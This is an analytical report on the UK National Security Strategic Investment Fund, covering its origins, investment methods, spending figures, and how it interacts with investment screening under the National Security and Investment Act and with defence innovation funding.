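# The UK National Security Strategic Investment Fund in British dual-use technology and AI security policy

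## What the fund is and the policies behind it

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) is the British government's venture capital fund for national security and defence. Since 2018 it has invested public money in young companies whose technology could be useful both to commercial customers and to the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the departments that work with them. NSSIF's *About us* page also calls it a "deep tech" fund, a term investors use for companies that depend on difficult science or engineering. A government company, British Technology Investments, makes the investments, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the fund's partner department.

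Technology with both commercial and security uses is called "dual-use". Face-matching software, for example, can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd. The government set up the fund jointly with the British Business Bank, its development bank for smaller businesses. According to the bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* page, the fund is meant to let security and defence users adopt the most innovative technology on the market quickly and at scale.

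NSSIF mainly buys equity, which is a share in the ownership of a company. An investor pays cash for new shares, and the company owes no interest or repayment. The investor gets money back only if someone later buys the shares, usually when a larger firm takes over the company or the company lists on a stock exchange. If the company fails, the investor normally loses the money. "Patient capital" is equity that an investor is prepared to hold for many years while a company develops.

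Young companies sell shares in rounds. A seed round is typically the first substantial sale to outside investors, often before the company has a finished product. Series A usually comes next, once the company has a working product or some early customers and the founders want money to grow. One investor normally leads the round by negotiating the price and terms, and the others co-invest. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that NSSIF typically co-invests at seed or Series A, and tends to take a minority stake and not to lead. His answer is on the *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) page of Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. Suppose investors value a company at £8 million before buying £2 million of new shares, which gives them a fifth of it. If NSSIF supplied £500,000 of the £2 million, it would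 own 5 per cent of the company, bought at the price the lead investor negotiated.

### From a line in the Budget to an £85 million programme

The fund began as economic policy. The chancellor announced it in November 2017 in the UK Government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017), which gave it one line in a box about finance for innovative firms. The box set out a plan to unlock more than £20 billion of patient capital over ten years. Its big items were £2.5 billion for a new investment fund inside the British Business Bank and up to £500 million to seed private "funds of funds", which invest in other funds. NSSIF was listed lower down without a sum, near new guidance for pension funds and a change to a tax relief.

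The Treasury wanted to fix a gap in the market for long-term investment. The UK Government's *Financing growth in innovative firms* (2017), a briefing issued with the Budget, argues that plenty of British start-ups grow fast for a while, but some very promising ones then struggle to find long-term investors. The shortage is worst for firms that must spend heavily before they have a proven business model, such as those turning laboratory research into a product. Private venture funds usually have to pay their own backers within a fixed period, often about ten years, so they are poorly suited to owning technologies that need longer.

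That diagnosis applies to innovative firms in general. The briefing contains no evidence that security technology companies did worse than the rest, so the case for a separate security fund has to rest on something else. The British Business Bank provided that case at the 2018 launch, when its notice of the £85 million NSSIF Programme listed three aims beyond those of its existing schemes. The first two were more early-stage and growth capital for British security technology companies, and investors whose strategies would support the government's security mission. The third was to help government adapt and adopt commercial security technology faster. Secrecy is as much an obstacle to this third aim as finance, because companies struggle to build products for the government if it will not describe its needs.

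At first the British Business Bank looked for fund managers, who would choose the companies themselves. A manager had to qualify under one of two existing schemes, Enterprise Capital Funds or British Patient Capital, and then show an investment strategy and technical expertise suited to dual-use technology. Managers who also obtained government accreditation could talk with officials about technologies with security uses. In its call for applications, the Bank invited other investors to consider investing alongside it. The £85 million was for an initial phase, and more might follow if it went well.

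People often explain NSSIF by comparing it with In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped to create in 1999 to bring commercial technology to American intelligence agencies. OpenVoiceNews' *UK Expands Covert Security Investment Fund Amid Rising Tech Threats* (2025) describes the British fund as modelled on the American one. That article is weak evidence for the fund's origins, and neither the Budget's line on the fund nor the Bank's launch notice mentions In-Q-Tel. Both organisations use investment to give security agencies early contact with start-ups. But In-Q-Tel is a separate organisation that deals with companies itself, whereas the British programme began as an extension of a development bank's schemes for private fund managers.

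### The strategy papers of 2021 and 2023

In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government published the Integrated Review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), a single strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy. Its most quoted ambition was for Britain to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. This included remaining "at least third in the world in relevant performance measures" for research and innovation, and having a leading edge in critical areas such as AI. The review did not name the measures. It cited Britain's fourth place in the Global Innovation Index and third place for "unicorns", private technology companies worth over $1 billion, so whether Britain already qualified as a superpower depended on which ranking was used.

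The Review gave NSSIF two sentences at most. The government presented it as one of several "more agile and affordable" routes to innovation and called it the state's corporate venturing arm for dual-use technology. It gave audio and visual processing, computational behavioural analysis, and identity technologies as examples of the fund's fields, which sound like the needs of an intelligence agency. The British Business Bank, welcoming the Review on the day it came out, repeated the superpower phrase but chose artificial intelligence, quantum computing and sensors as its examples. The two lists are compatible, since much audio and video processing uses AI, but the Bank's seems aimed more at investors.

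Under the government's "own, collaborate, access" approach, Britain would decide for each important technology whether to lead its development at home, contribute something distinctive to a joint effort, or obtain it from elsewhere through deals and relationships. The government listed schemes for investing in science and technology companies among the tools for "access". It did not name NSSIF there, though the description fits. On this reading, a stake in a start-up is mainly a way to obtain what the company makes. It does not by itself secure British ownership, especially if it is a small minority holding.

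The Review's annex of spending decisions lists no money for NSSIF. It includes at least £6.6 billion for defence research and development over four years, and £695 million of extra research funding for the security and intelligence agencies. The government also promised at least £800 million for a new agency for high-risk research. Its pledge to raise research spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027 was weaker than it looks, because the target covered the whole economy and so depended on private companies. On AI, the Review mostly described existing work, including a partnership of nearly £1 billion between government, industry and universities, and said that a review of the country's AI needs for the next decade was under way.

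The Ministry of Defence's *Defence and Security Industrial Strategy* (2021), a companion paper published the same month, explained that NSSIF provided equity indirectly, through fund managers, and invested directly only "in specific circumstances". It said the fund could be used for more defence work as well as security. The ministry would identify priority dual-use technologies, tell the market about them, and lend the government's technical experts to help with investments. The strategy's reasoning was that industry, working for commercial customers, drives the vast majority of technological advances, so the armed forces cannot rely on their own laboratories.

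This was a statement of intent with no budget and no target for the defence share. More than four years later, in a December 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025) page, Narayan told Parliament that NSSIF still did not set aside part of its allocation for defence alone, because its companies' technologies were relevant across security and defence. That may be a sensible way to run a dual-use fund, but it makes it hard to tell whether the 2021 intention had any effect. The ministry's promises to publish a defence AI strategy and invest in a defence AI centre were easier to check.

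In March 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rishi Sunak's government revised the strategy in its *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*. The document named five priority technologies: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. It made DSIT, then a new department, responsible for coordinating science and technology policy. It also announced a task force of government and industry to build British capability in foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The task force was the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute.

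In the Refresh, ministers also committed to spend £20 billion a year on research and development by 2024–25, and put about £500 million behind the first projects of a new science and technology framework. The £500 million was for "new and existing funding", which leaves open how much of it was extra. The chapter on strategic advantage does not mention NSSIF, although it lists public and private financing among the framework's concerns and is where one would most expect to find the fund. Two years earlier, ministers had presented NSSIF as a route to new security capabilities.

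### What "strategic advantage" means

"Strategic advantage" was the formal aim behind the superpower slogan in both reviews. The Refresh defines it as "the UK's relative ability to achieve our objectives compared to our competitors", so its meaning depends on what those objectives are.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, found that people who work with the term understand it differently. Its paper *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025) draws on 57 semi-structured interviews: 30 with people in the public sector, 14 with academics, 10 with people in private companies and 3 with people in think tanks or civil society. The researchers first reviewed open sources between February and May 2024, and held a roundtable with private-sector participants that December. All of the work was unclassified,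 and the interviewees were anonymous. Some of them introduced the researchers to further contacts in non-public roles.

The study's main finding is that government policy contains no agreed definition of strategic advantage. The UK government paid for the study, and more than half the interviewees worked in the public sector, but this does little to undermine the finding because it is unwelcome to the funder. The Refresh's one-sentence description does not really contradict the finding either, since it falls short of a definition that departments share and can test themselves against. Hüsch and Buckley point out that it is unclear whether the advantage should lie in research, in turning research into products, or in adopting the products. Some interviewees rejected the premise altogether, including an academic who thought the talk of a technology race was a nationalistic argument that misunderstood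 how science works.

Whether the advantage lies in commercialisation or adoption affects how an investment fund should judge a deal. If it lies in commercialisation, the company needs to grow in Britain. If it lies in adoption, the product needs to reach an intelligence officer or a soldier, and the deal can succeed even if an American firm buys the company a year later.

There is still a case for keeping the aim broad. Hüsch and Buckley argue that technologies such as AI and quantum computing help Britain pursue its core interests even when those interests change. Investment in them can serve defence, economic resilience and influence abroad at once. Advantage also depends on what rivals are doing, so a precise target written in 2021 might have been out of date by 2023. A venture fund in particular needs room to back things that nobody had listed in advance.

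But government can keep a broad aim and still set narrow priorities, as the RUSI paper recommends. The paper calls for government to choose particular uses of AI instead of "AI", say who is accountable for each, and state which technologies are not priorities, as the Netherlands does. It also recommends replacing the superpower ambition with the aim of being a medium-sized partner that matters in some fields. That seems the better course, because vague goals mostly protect a fund from being judged, even though flexibility in how it meets them is useful.

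### Growth first, and the promise to scale up

Hüsch and Buckley describe a shift in language after Labour took office in July 2024, from the Conservatives' talk of superpowers and strategic advantage to "mission driven economic growth". Their interviewees disagreed about how strategic advantage and growth fit together. The change was partly in which goal came first, since the 2021 Review had also promised prosperity from science and technology, and the security objective remained under Labour. NSSIF was fairly well suited to the new emphasis because it began in a Budget plan for growing firms.

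The new government promised the fund more money. An MP cited page 42 of the June 2025 National Security Strategy and asked the Treasury what progress it had made on scaling up NSSIF. James Murray, chief secretary to the Treasury, replied on 20 October that the recent Spending Review had included the expansion and that further funding would come from the next financial year, which began in April 2026. Officials were working out how to run the fund so that it would benefit both the national security and defence community and "start-ups across the country". His reply, on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025) page, gives no amount. For scale, NSSIF committed £14,863,000 to investments in 2024–25, according to a December 2025 ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025) page about dual-use technologies.

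## How the fund invests, and what it has spent

NSSIF buys stakes in companies, invests in private venture funds, pays companies to develop products with government users, and briefs officials on technology markets. The government has published some figures for the investments but very little about the rest.

### Direct stakes in companies

NSSIF usually invests directly by joining a funding round that private investors are already putting together. It invests on commercial terms, so it expects a financial return as well as a security benefit. According to NSSIF's *Investment Pathways* page, the technology must have the potential to transform what security and defence users can do. NSSIF also looks for companies it can help with more than money. It might find an early government customer, whose purchase shows other buyers that the product is worth having, or support a market that venture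 capital overlooks.

The fund aims to help overlooked markets, but it usually follows a lead investor. If venture capital has ignored a company altogether, there is no round for NSSIF to join. It can probably help most where private investors are interested but need some reassurance.

Greenjets, a British company that makes propulsion systems for aircraft, is a typical case. It raised $40 million in a Series A round led by Blossom Capital, a venture firm. NSSIF invested alongside the NATO Innovation Fund and existing investors. The $40 million is the total from all investors, so it is a poor guide to how much public money went in.

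### Commitments to venture funds

NSSIF also backs venture funds whose private managers choose which companies to invest in. NSSIF's *Investment Partners* page lists 16 of these managers, including Amadeus Capital Partners and Cambridge Innovation Capital. The managers need security vetting because they discuss the government's technology needs with officials.

*National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF)* (2020), the British Business Bank's guidance for applicants, describes the application procedure. A firm approaches the Bank, whose staff check whether it might qualify under either of the two existing schemes. The firm then names its main shareholders and any notable affiliations, and provides personal details of at least two senior people, including their home addresses, nationalities and places of birth. NSSIF uses this information for an initial security check and makes a first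 assessment of the firm's technical expertise.

Firms that pass may pitch to the Bank's team, sometimes with NSSIF staff present. The Bank then decides whether to begin detailed financial checks, and NSSIF decides separately whether to begin accreditation. The application stops unless both agree to proceed. For accreditation, the firm and its senior staff need a high level of government security clearance, and the firm must show expertise in the government's chosen technology areas. The Bank's investment committee makes the final decision, but it cannot make an award under the programme until NSSIF confirms the accreditation.

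NSSIF and the Bank can therefore each keep a manager out of the programme, NSSIF through its vetting and the Bank if it thinks the manager is a poor investor. The Bank can still use its ordinary schemes to back an unvetted manager, but that manager does not get access to NSSIF.

Vetting continues after the award. At least two accredited people must spend an agreed minimum amount of time on the investment, and if one of them leaves or loses accreditation, the Bank may suspend new investments until it has approved a replacement. The manager and government specialists exchange technical information through an advisory panel, and NSSIF receives the fund's regular reports. NSSIF can refuse or withdraw accreditation without giving reasons. This is normal for security vetting, but a rejected firm cannot tell whether the problem was a person's background or the firm's technical record, which it could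 improve.

Accredited managers can also invest outside security technology. The Bank asks for a strategy with "a significant element" of dual-use technology and leaves the choice of companies to the manager.

### Work programmes and market insight

A work programme is a research and development contract. NSSIF pays a company to develop its product, while government users test it and tell the company what they need changed. Unlike an equity investment, the contract does not require the company to give up shares.

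For some start-ups this may be worth more than equity, because many investors can supply cash but few can arrange for an intelligence officer to try the product. The risk is that a small company could spend a year adapting its product to one secretive customer and end up with something nobody else wants to buy. NSSIF's *What we do* page describes the contracts without giving their number or value.

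The fund's other service is analysing new technologies and markets for officials who decide what to buy or support. NSSIF says this helps hundreds of policymakers each year, but that figure is little evidence that they make better decisions.

### Who sets demand, who decides and who owns the stakes

Demand comes from the fund's customers in the national security and defence community. Hüsch and Buckley describe NSSIF as guided by the intelligence community in particular. NSSIF's *Our priorities* page lists four themes: AI and data; quantum, semiconductors and advanced computing; space and communications; and emerging technology such as engineering biology. AI and data make up much of what customers ask for. According to the British Business Bank's *Co-investing in advanced technologies* page, NSSIF also invests where it can "foresee" demand, which gives its staff a good deal of discretion.

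Paloma McGuiness became the fund's acting chief executive in early 2026, and NSSIF has since made her appointment permanent. In its public description of direct investment, NSSIF does not say who gives final approval to a deal.

British Technology Investments makes only the direct investments. The money for venture funds goes through the Bank's two schemes, British Patient Capital and Enterprise Capital Funds. The scheme holds an interest in the venture fund, which owns the shares in each company, so the public's interest in a company can be two steps removed from NSSIF.

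Control of the fund has shifted between departments, but the Bank remains involved. In its 2020 guidance the Bank called its partner "NSSIF, part of HM Government", without naming a department. By November 2025, DSIT set the fund's mandate and policy, while the Bank provided operational support and the investment platform, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament from Blair McDougall, a junior business minister. He gave no date for DSIT taking charge of policy. The business secretary, the Bank's sole shareholder, had not met the fund's representatives since taking office.

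This is consistent with DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, which lists British Technology Investments among the bodies that receive grant in aid, meaning general funding from a parent department (DSIT, 2026). The report records no staff for the company, which suggests that it exists mainly to hold investments chosen by people who work elsewhere. A different body, the NESTA Trust, holds all of the DSIT group's interests in investment funds, so NSSIF's venture fund commitments evidently remain with the Bank.

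### The June 2023 figures

A Department for Business and Trade answer on Parallel Parliament gives the fullest breakdown of NSSIF's investments. As of June 2023, NSSIF had committed £220 million to venture funds backed by the Bank, compared with £85 million in its first phase. Of the £220 million, £92 million had reached 217 companies.

The two sums differ mostly because of how venture funds work. An investor commits an amount at the start, and the manager calls for the cash over several years as it finds companies to invest in. Some of the commitment also normally pays the manager's fees. The £128 million that had not reached companies was therefore not necessarily idle or late.

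| Technology area | Invested through venture funds by June 2023 |
|---|---:|
| Data analytics and AI | £28.6m |
| Financial technologies | £21.7m |
| Cyber security | £14.0m |
| Biorisk and medical technology | £10.8m |
| Identity technologies | £6.8m |
| Sensors, novel materials and power sources | £2.9m |
| Quantum technologies | £2.1m |
| Commercial space, platforms and robotics | £1.6m |
| Computational behavioural analysis | £1.3m |
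| Audio and visual processing | £1.1m |
| Internet of things and the evolving environment | £1.0m |
| Novel data transport | £0.1m |

Data analytics and AI, financial technology and cyber security received 70 per cent of the money. The three fields that the Integrated Review gave as examples of the fund's work (audio and visual processing, behavioural analysis and identity technologies) together received a tenth. One likely reason is that private managers choose from the companies that come to them, and Britain has many financial software start-ups. Financial technology has security uses, such as tracing illicit money, but it received ten times as much as quantum technology, and it is hard to believe that intelligence agencies would have chosen that split themselves.

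The table leaves out direct stakes, so it may understate NSSIF's interest in some fields. For instance, NSSIF now says it supplies at least 4 per cent of British quantum investment, but it does not give the period or the total behind that percentage.

Dividing £92 million by 217 gives an average of about £424,000 per company, but this does not measure the size of a typical investment. If NSSIF supplied a fifth of a venture fund's money and the fund put £2 million into a company, NSSIF's share would be £400,000, but the company would receive the full £2 million.

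### Why £7.80 of private money is not £7.80 of impact

Private investors had put in £718 million alongside NSSIF by June 2023, or about £7.80 for every pound of the £92 million in public money. The British Business Bank says private investment "leverages" every pound because NSSIF co-invests.

The word suggests that the public money brought in the private money, but the ratio cannot show that. Suppose a company wants to raise £8.8 million and private investors have already offered all of it. If NSSIF then takes £1 million of the round, the ratio of private to public money is 7.8 to 1, even though the fund has displaced £1 million of private investment. The ratio would also be 7.8 to 1 if the same investors had refused to commit until NSSIF did, in which case the public money would have made the whole round possible.

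The ratio also rises when NSSIF contributes less to a round. If it had put only £500,000 into that £8.8 million round, it could have reported £16.60 of private money for every public pound. Because NSSIF usually follows another investor's lead, it will report high leverage whether or not it influences other investors.

The ratio is also somewhat uncertain, because the department did not say whether the £718 million went into the venture funds, the companies, or both. If private investors committed all of it to the funds, it should be compared with NSSIF's £220 million commitment, and the ratio would fall to about £3.30 for every £1 from NSSIF.

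To measure the fund's effect, an evaluator would need to know how much companies could have raised without it. The evaluator could compare the companies NSSIF backed with similar ones it nearly backed, or ask the private investors when they decided to invest.

### Spending since 2024

The newer figures measure different things. In December 2025, Narayan, the DSIT minister, said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that NSSIF had "committed" £14.863 million for investments in the 2024–25 financial year. In March 2026, he said in another answer there that it had invested £8.6 million through direct equity in the same year.

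Narayan did not explain the £6.3 million difference, which could be commitments to venture funds, or direct deals that NSSIF had agreed but not yet paid for. The larger figure may well include the smaller, so adding them together could count the same money twice. Both MPs asked about money since Labour took office on 5 July 2024, but the answers cover the financial year that began that April. They therefore include three months under the previous government and omit everything after March 2025.

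The £220 million averages about £44 million a year over the five years from the programme's launch to June 2023, three times what NSSIF committed in 2024–25. The difference could reflect a real slowdown or an accident of timing, since a single large commitment to a venture fund can greatly change a year's total.

Narayan also promised that accounts for 2025–26 would follow. According to DSIT's own accounts, published in July 2026, bodies in its group bought £34 million of shares in private companies that year, up from £10 million the year before. The £8.6 million of direct equity would account for most of the £10 million, if DSIT counted it in the same way. British Technology Investments bought at most about £34 million of shares in 2025–26, and possibly much less, because DSIT combines its holdings with those of the NESTA Trust and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder.

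DSIT also reports net expenditure of minus £24 million for British Technology Investments in 2025–26, which means a gain. DSIT does not explain the gain, but it probably came from higher valuations or sales of shares. If it came mostly from valuations, it deserves some caution, because shares in private companies have no market price and the gain can disappear before anyone sells.

The company's accounts may eventually give more detail. It filed earlier accounts in January and December 2024, according to *British Technology Investments Limited*, a page on the company-data website Endole, so its 2025–26 accounts may not appear until around the end of 2026. They may still reveal little, because it files as a small company and can legally disclose less.

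In a separate December 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said NSSIF's new allocation was up to £330 million for the four years from April 2026. If the fund receives and spends all of it, its spending will average £82.5 million a year, more than five times its commitments in 2024–25.

### Is the money spread too thinly?

Hüsch and Buckley's participants valued the signal that government investment sends to private investors. Even a modest sum from a security or defence body can help a company raise more money, because it suggests that the technology matters to a serious customer. But several participants in the December 2024 roundtable agreed that NSSIF spreads its investments across too many technologies, with too many small funding opportunities and not enough "large bets".

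Neither opinion rests on much evidence. The criticism comes from one meeting of private-sector participants, some of whom may have hoped for larger investments from the fund themselves. The praise comes from Hüsch and Buckley, who name NSSIF as a mechanism that later attracted private capital, but their reference for this is the British Business Bank's own page about the fund.

There is a good case for taking many small stakes. Most start-ups fail, and investors are bad at predicting which will succeed. If each company independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing something that an intelligence agency ends up relying on, a fund with 10 companies has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and a fund with 50 has about a 92 per cent chance. Small stakes also suit a government that mainly wants early access to a product and does not want to run the company.

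The weakness in this argument is that a company's chances depend partly on how much money it gets. A software firm can often reach its first customers on a few million pounds, but a company making chips or satellites may need many times that before it has anything to sell. If the fund gives ten such companies too little, all ten can fail for the same reason. Hüsch and Buckley's interviewees were nearly unanimous that British companies struggle to get from a prototype to a working product, and more small first cheques will not do much to solve that problem.

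The June 2023 figures support only part of the criticism. Three areas had received 70 per cent of the money, so NSSIF was not spreading it evenly across technologies. The criticism better fits the areas that had received little funding, such as quantum technology, with £2.1 million in total, and novel data transport, with £100,000.

The budget also limited the size of NSSIF's investments. A single £10 million investment would have exceeded all its direct equity spending in 2024–25, the year of the roundtable. From 2026, with £82.5 million a year, it could afford several of that size, so a continued lack of large investments would much more clearly be a choice.

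The signal that an NSSIF investment sends to other investors may be a reason to make fewer investments. They can infer from a direct stake that someone with access to government users looked at the company and liked it, but when one of NSSIF's 16 partner firms buys the stake, they learn only that a vetted manager liked it. Most of the 217 companies probably gained little from the government's name. The most sensible course seems to be to keep making small first investments, then put much larger sums into the few companies whose products government users have tested and want. NSSIF is unusually well placed to do this because it should be able to identify those companies through its work programmes.

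### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot check whether NSSIF works in this way. The most important missing information is which products the agencies and armed forces went on to use. It makes sense to keep that secret, because a hostile state would like to know what software British intelligence relies on. The price of each stake is also sensitive, but for commercial reasons that apply to any venture investor.

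Other gaps in disclosure are harder to defend. When an MP asked for the average value of an award to a small defence company, Narayan described the fund's approach but gave no figure, according to Parallel Parliament. He said NSSIF's website has details of "many" of its portfolio companies, so the public list is incomplete and readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. When asked for funding by industrial sector, he gave only the £330 million total.

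The government has already published a breakdown by technology for June 2023, with no obvious harm to security. It could do the same each year, and add the number of companies, the total spent on work programmes and the number of investments written off. These figures would not identify a product or its user, and they would let Parliament see whether the fund is using its much larger budget to make larger investments or just more of them.

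## Investment screening and defence innovation funding alongside the fund

NSSIF usually owns too little of a company to decide who buys it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets ministers examine an acquisition, and attach conditions to it or block it if they find a risk to national security. The Ministry of Defence also pays the same young companies for research. A start-up working on security technology could easily deal with NSSIF, NSI Act screening and the ministry in its first few years.

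### How screening works

The Act took effect in January 2022. A buyer must notify the government before completing a deal if the company does certain kinds of work in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy and the deal would take the buyer's shares or votes above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. The first threshold matters because anyone with more than 25 per cent of the votes can block a British company's most important decisions, such as changing its constitution, which require 75 per cent. A buyer must also notify if it would gain enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution alone.

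The 17 areas include defence, quantum technologies, satellites and AI. The regulations define AI as technology for programming or training software or a device to perceive an environment using data, interpret data through automated processing meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective. That definition alone would cover very many software companies, so the company must also be researching, developing or producing technology that uses AI to identify or track objects, people or events, or for advanced robotics or cyber security. The AI rules therefore cover a company whose AI recognises faces, but normally not one whose AI writes advertisements.

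If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023). The buyer can apply afterwards to have the deal validated, but risks prosecution or a fine of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. By March 2026, the government had not fined anyone for failing to notify, according to the law firm White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

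Ministers can also "call in" deals that nobody had to notify, including purchases of smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company and purchases of assets such as intellectual property. Ministers generally have up to five years after completion to call in a deal, so some buyers notify voluntarily.

The Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants, handles the cases. Once it accepts a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts a closer assessment of another 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees. They then clear the deal or make a "final order", which can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind a completed one. According to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), the government must publish a notice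 of each final order but need not publish anything about individual deals before that stage. Outsiders therefore learn little about deals that ministers call in and then clear.

### The figures for 2025–26

Notifications rose 16 per cent to 1,324 in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The table combines the Cabinet Office's figures with those in two law firms' summaries, Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

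| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Share of reviewed notifications called in | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| All call-ins, including deals nobody notified | 56 | 60 |
| Cleared after a call-in | 35 | 44 |
| Withdrawn after a call-in | 5 | 4 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Of which blocked or unwound a deal | 1 | 1 |

The volume is unsurprising, because ministers expected between 1,000 and 1,830 notifications a year when they proposed the law in 2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The first full year brought only 866.

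Goodwin puts the rate of intervention at about 1.1 per cent of notified deals, counting the nine final orders and the four withdrawals. The rate was much higher for deals that ministers had called in. Of the 57 such cases that ended during the year, 13 (23 per cent) ended in an order or a withdrawal.

The one blocked deal was a joint venture between Versarien, a British advanced materials company, and a Chinese firm, Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology. Buyers with links to China made fewer than 5 per cent of notifications but were involved in 30 per cent of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. Buyers with links to Britain were involved in five of the orders. These counts can overlap because a deal can have several buyers and a buyer can have links to more than one country.

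The Cabinet Office's summary gives no figure for AI, but AI's share of notifications can have been no higher than the 20 per cent for critical suppliers to government, the third most common area. AI companies evidently have to notify fairly often, since Harbottle & Lewis' *National Security and Investment Act 2021 BEIS publish first annual report* lists AI among the five most common areas in the Act's first months. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the government called in deals in every area except synthetic biology, so at least one call-in involved AI. Advanced materials came first in the firm's list of areas linked to final orders, with five. AI is not on that list, so the serious problems the government found in 2025–26 were in other areas.

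### The planned change to the AI rules

The government consulted between July and October 2025 on new definitions of the sensitive areas. The AI definition drew 25 responses, more than any other. Ministers had proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally and to add some developers of new AI capabilities. Several respondents thought the revised definition would still cover routine, low-risk business, and some wanted a threshold based on computing power.

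In its March 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. Companies that license another firm's AI, or that only make minor changes or run tests while installing it, would mostly be exempt. This seems sensible, because a bank that uses a commercial chatbot has little that a hostile buyer could not get by subscribing to the same chatbot.

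Ministers also plan to add water companies and third-party data centres, give semiconductors and critical minerals their own categories, and exempt some internal reorganisations. They estimated that the new definitions would lead to anything from about 10 fewer notifications a year to about 35 more, a change of less than 3 per cent of the current total (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The changes need secondary legislation, which was still outstanding in late September 2026, and the old definitions apply until it takes effect.

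### Paying for research: DASA and UKDI

A company with a military use for its product can ask the Ministry of Defence to pay for development before any investor is interested. From 2016 a common route was the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA). It ran themed competitions, in which government users described a problem and companies proposed solutions by a deadline. It also considered unsolicited ideas through an open call. Government assessors judged the proposals, and DASA offered the winners contracts to develop and test them.

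Like NSSIF's work programmes, DASA's contracts paid for agreed research, and the ministry took no shares. The company could not spend this money on a sales team, as it could with investors' money, and the ministry made no profit if the company was later sold. A contract to test a prototype did not commit the ministry to buying the finished product, so a company could succeed in the trial and still have no customer.

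DASA's 2025 Growth Impact Report faces the same problem as NSSIF's leverage ratio, because DASA picked companies that its assessors already thought promising, and some would have grown anyway. Even proof that the contracts caused growth would not show that the armed forces got equipment they could use.

In 2025 the government announced UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), with a protected budget of £400 million, to bring together the Ministry of Defence's scattered innovation teams, including DASA. UKDI's budget is nearly five times the £82.5 million a year NSSIF can spend on average from April 2026, so the ministry will matter more to many defence start-ups as a customer than NSSIF does as an investor.

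UKDI and NSSIF funding works best in sequence. A UKDI trial can show that a product works for a military user, and NSSIF can then help pay for the staff and equipment that a research contract does not cover. NSSIF's investors therefore need to know how the trial went. Hüsch and Buckley found that partnerships between government and technology companies rely heavily on personal relationships, which are a fragile way to pass on trial results.

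### An invented example: tracking ships from space

Suppose a British start-up has built an AI model that finds ships in satellite images, including ships that have switched off their tracking signals. The company and all the figures here are invented.

UKDI pays the company £200,000 to test the model on images of the North Sea. The Ministry of Defence is acting as a customer, and its rights come from the contract. The contract may also bring the company into a second sensitive area besides AI, because the Act's definition of defence work covers even indirect subcontractors to the ministry, as White & Case note.

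A year later the company raises £2.5 million at a valuation of £10 million, including the new money. A private investor leads with £1.5 million, and NSSIF invests £600,000 through British Technology Investments, which receives 6 per cent of the shares. NSSIF has an ordinary shareholder's rights and any others it negotiated. No investor in the round crosses 25 per cent, so none of them has to notify.

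A foreign satellite company then offers the start-up £9 million for new shares that would give it a 30 per cent stake. The company must notify the government because the stake is above 25 per cent and the start-up develops AI that tracks objects. The planned reform would not change this, since the start-up created the model itself. A British buyer would also have to notify the government.

The Investment Security Unit now takes over, using powers under the Act. In 2025–26 it took 11 working days on average to accept a mandatory notification, typically another 29 to call a deal in, and about 24 more to clear a called-in deal. The total is 64 working days, or roughly 13 weeks, and longer if the unit pauses the review to ask for information. According to Clifford Chance, the median time from notification to final order was 122 working days, or about five and a half months.

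If the start-up has £900,000 left and spends £200,000 a month, it can survive the 13 weeks but would run out of money before a typical final order, even if it agreed to everything the government wanted. NSSIF might help most at this point by buying more shares to keep the company solvent.

If ministers saw a risk, they would probably let the deal go ahead with conditions. They might restrict who can see the model and the images, or require the company to tell the government before taking certain actions. They could also block the deal.

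The foreign offer values NSSIF's stake at £1.26 million, more than double what NSSIF paid. As an investor, NSSIF has a reason to want the deal to go through, even if the intelligence officers who use the product would prefer that it did not.

If the buyer had asked for 24 per cent, it would probably not have had to notify. Ministers could still have called the deal in if the stake gave the buyer material influence, so a careful buyer might have notified anyway.

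### Do the instruments pull against each other?

Industry participants in the RUSI roundtable said that security controls can narrow both the markets a company can sell to and the investors it can raise money from. This matters more in Britain than in the United States, because British companies that need large sums often have to look abroad, and screening may rule out some foreign investors or slow them down.

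The government responds that screening affects very few deals. In 2025–26 it cleared 95.6 per cent of the notifications it reviewed without further action, and it always decided within 30 working days whether to call a deal in. But the 30 days begin only when the unit accepts a notification. The average wait for acceptance rose from four working days in 2022–23 to seven in 2024–25, and later to 11.

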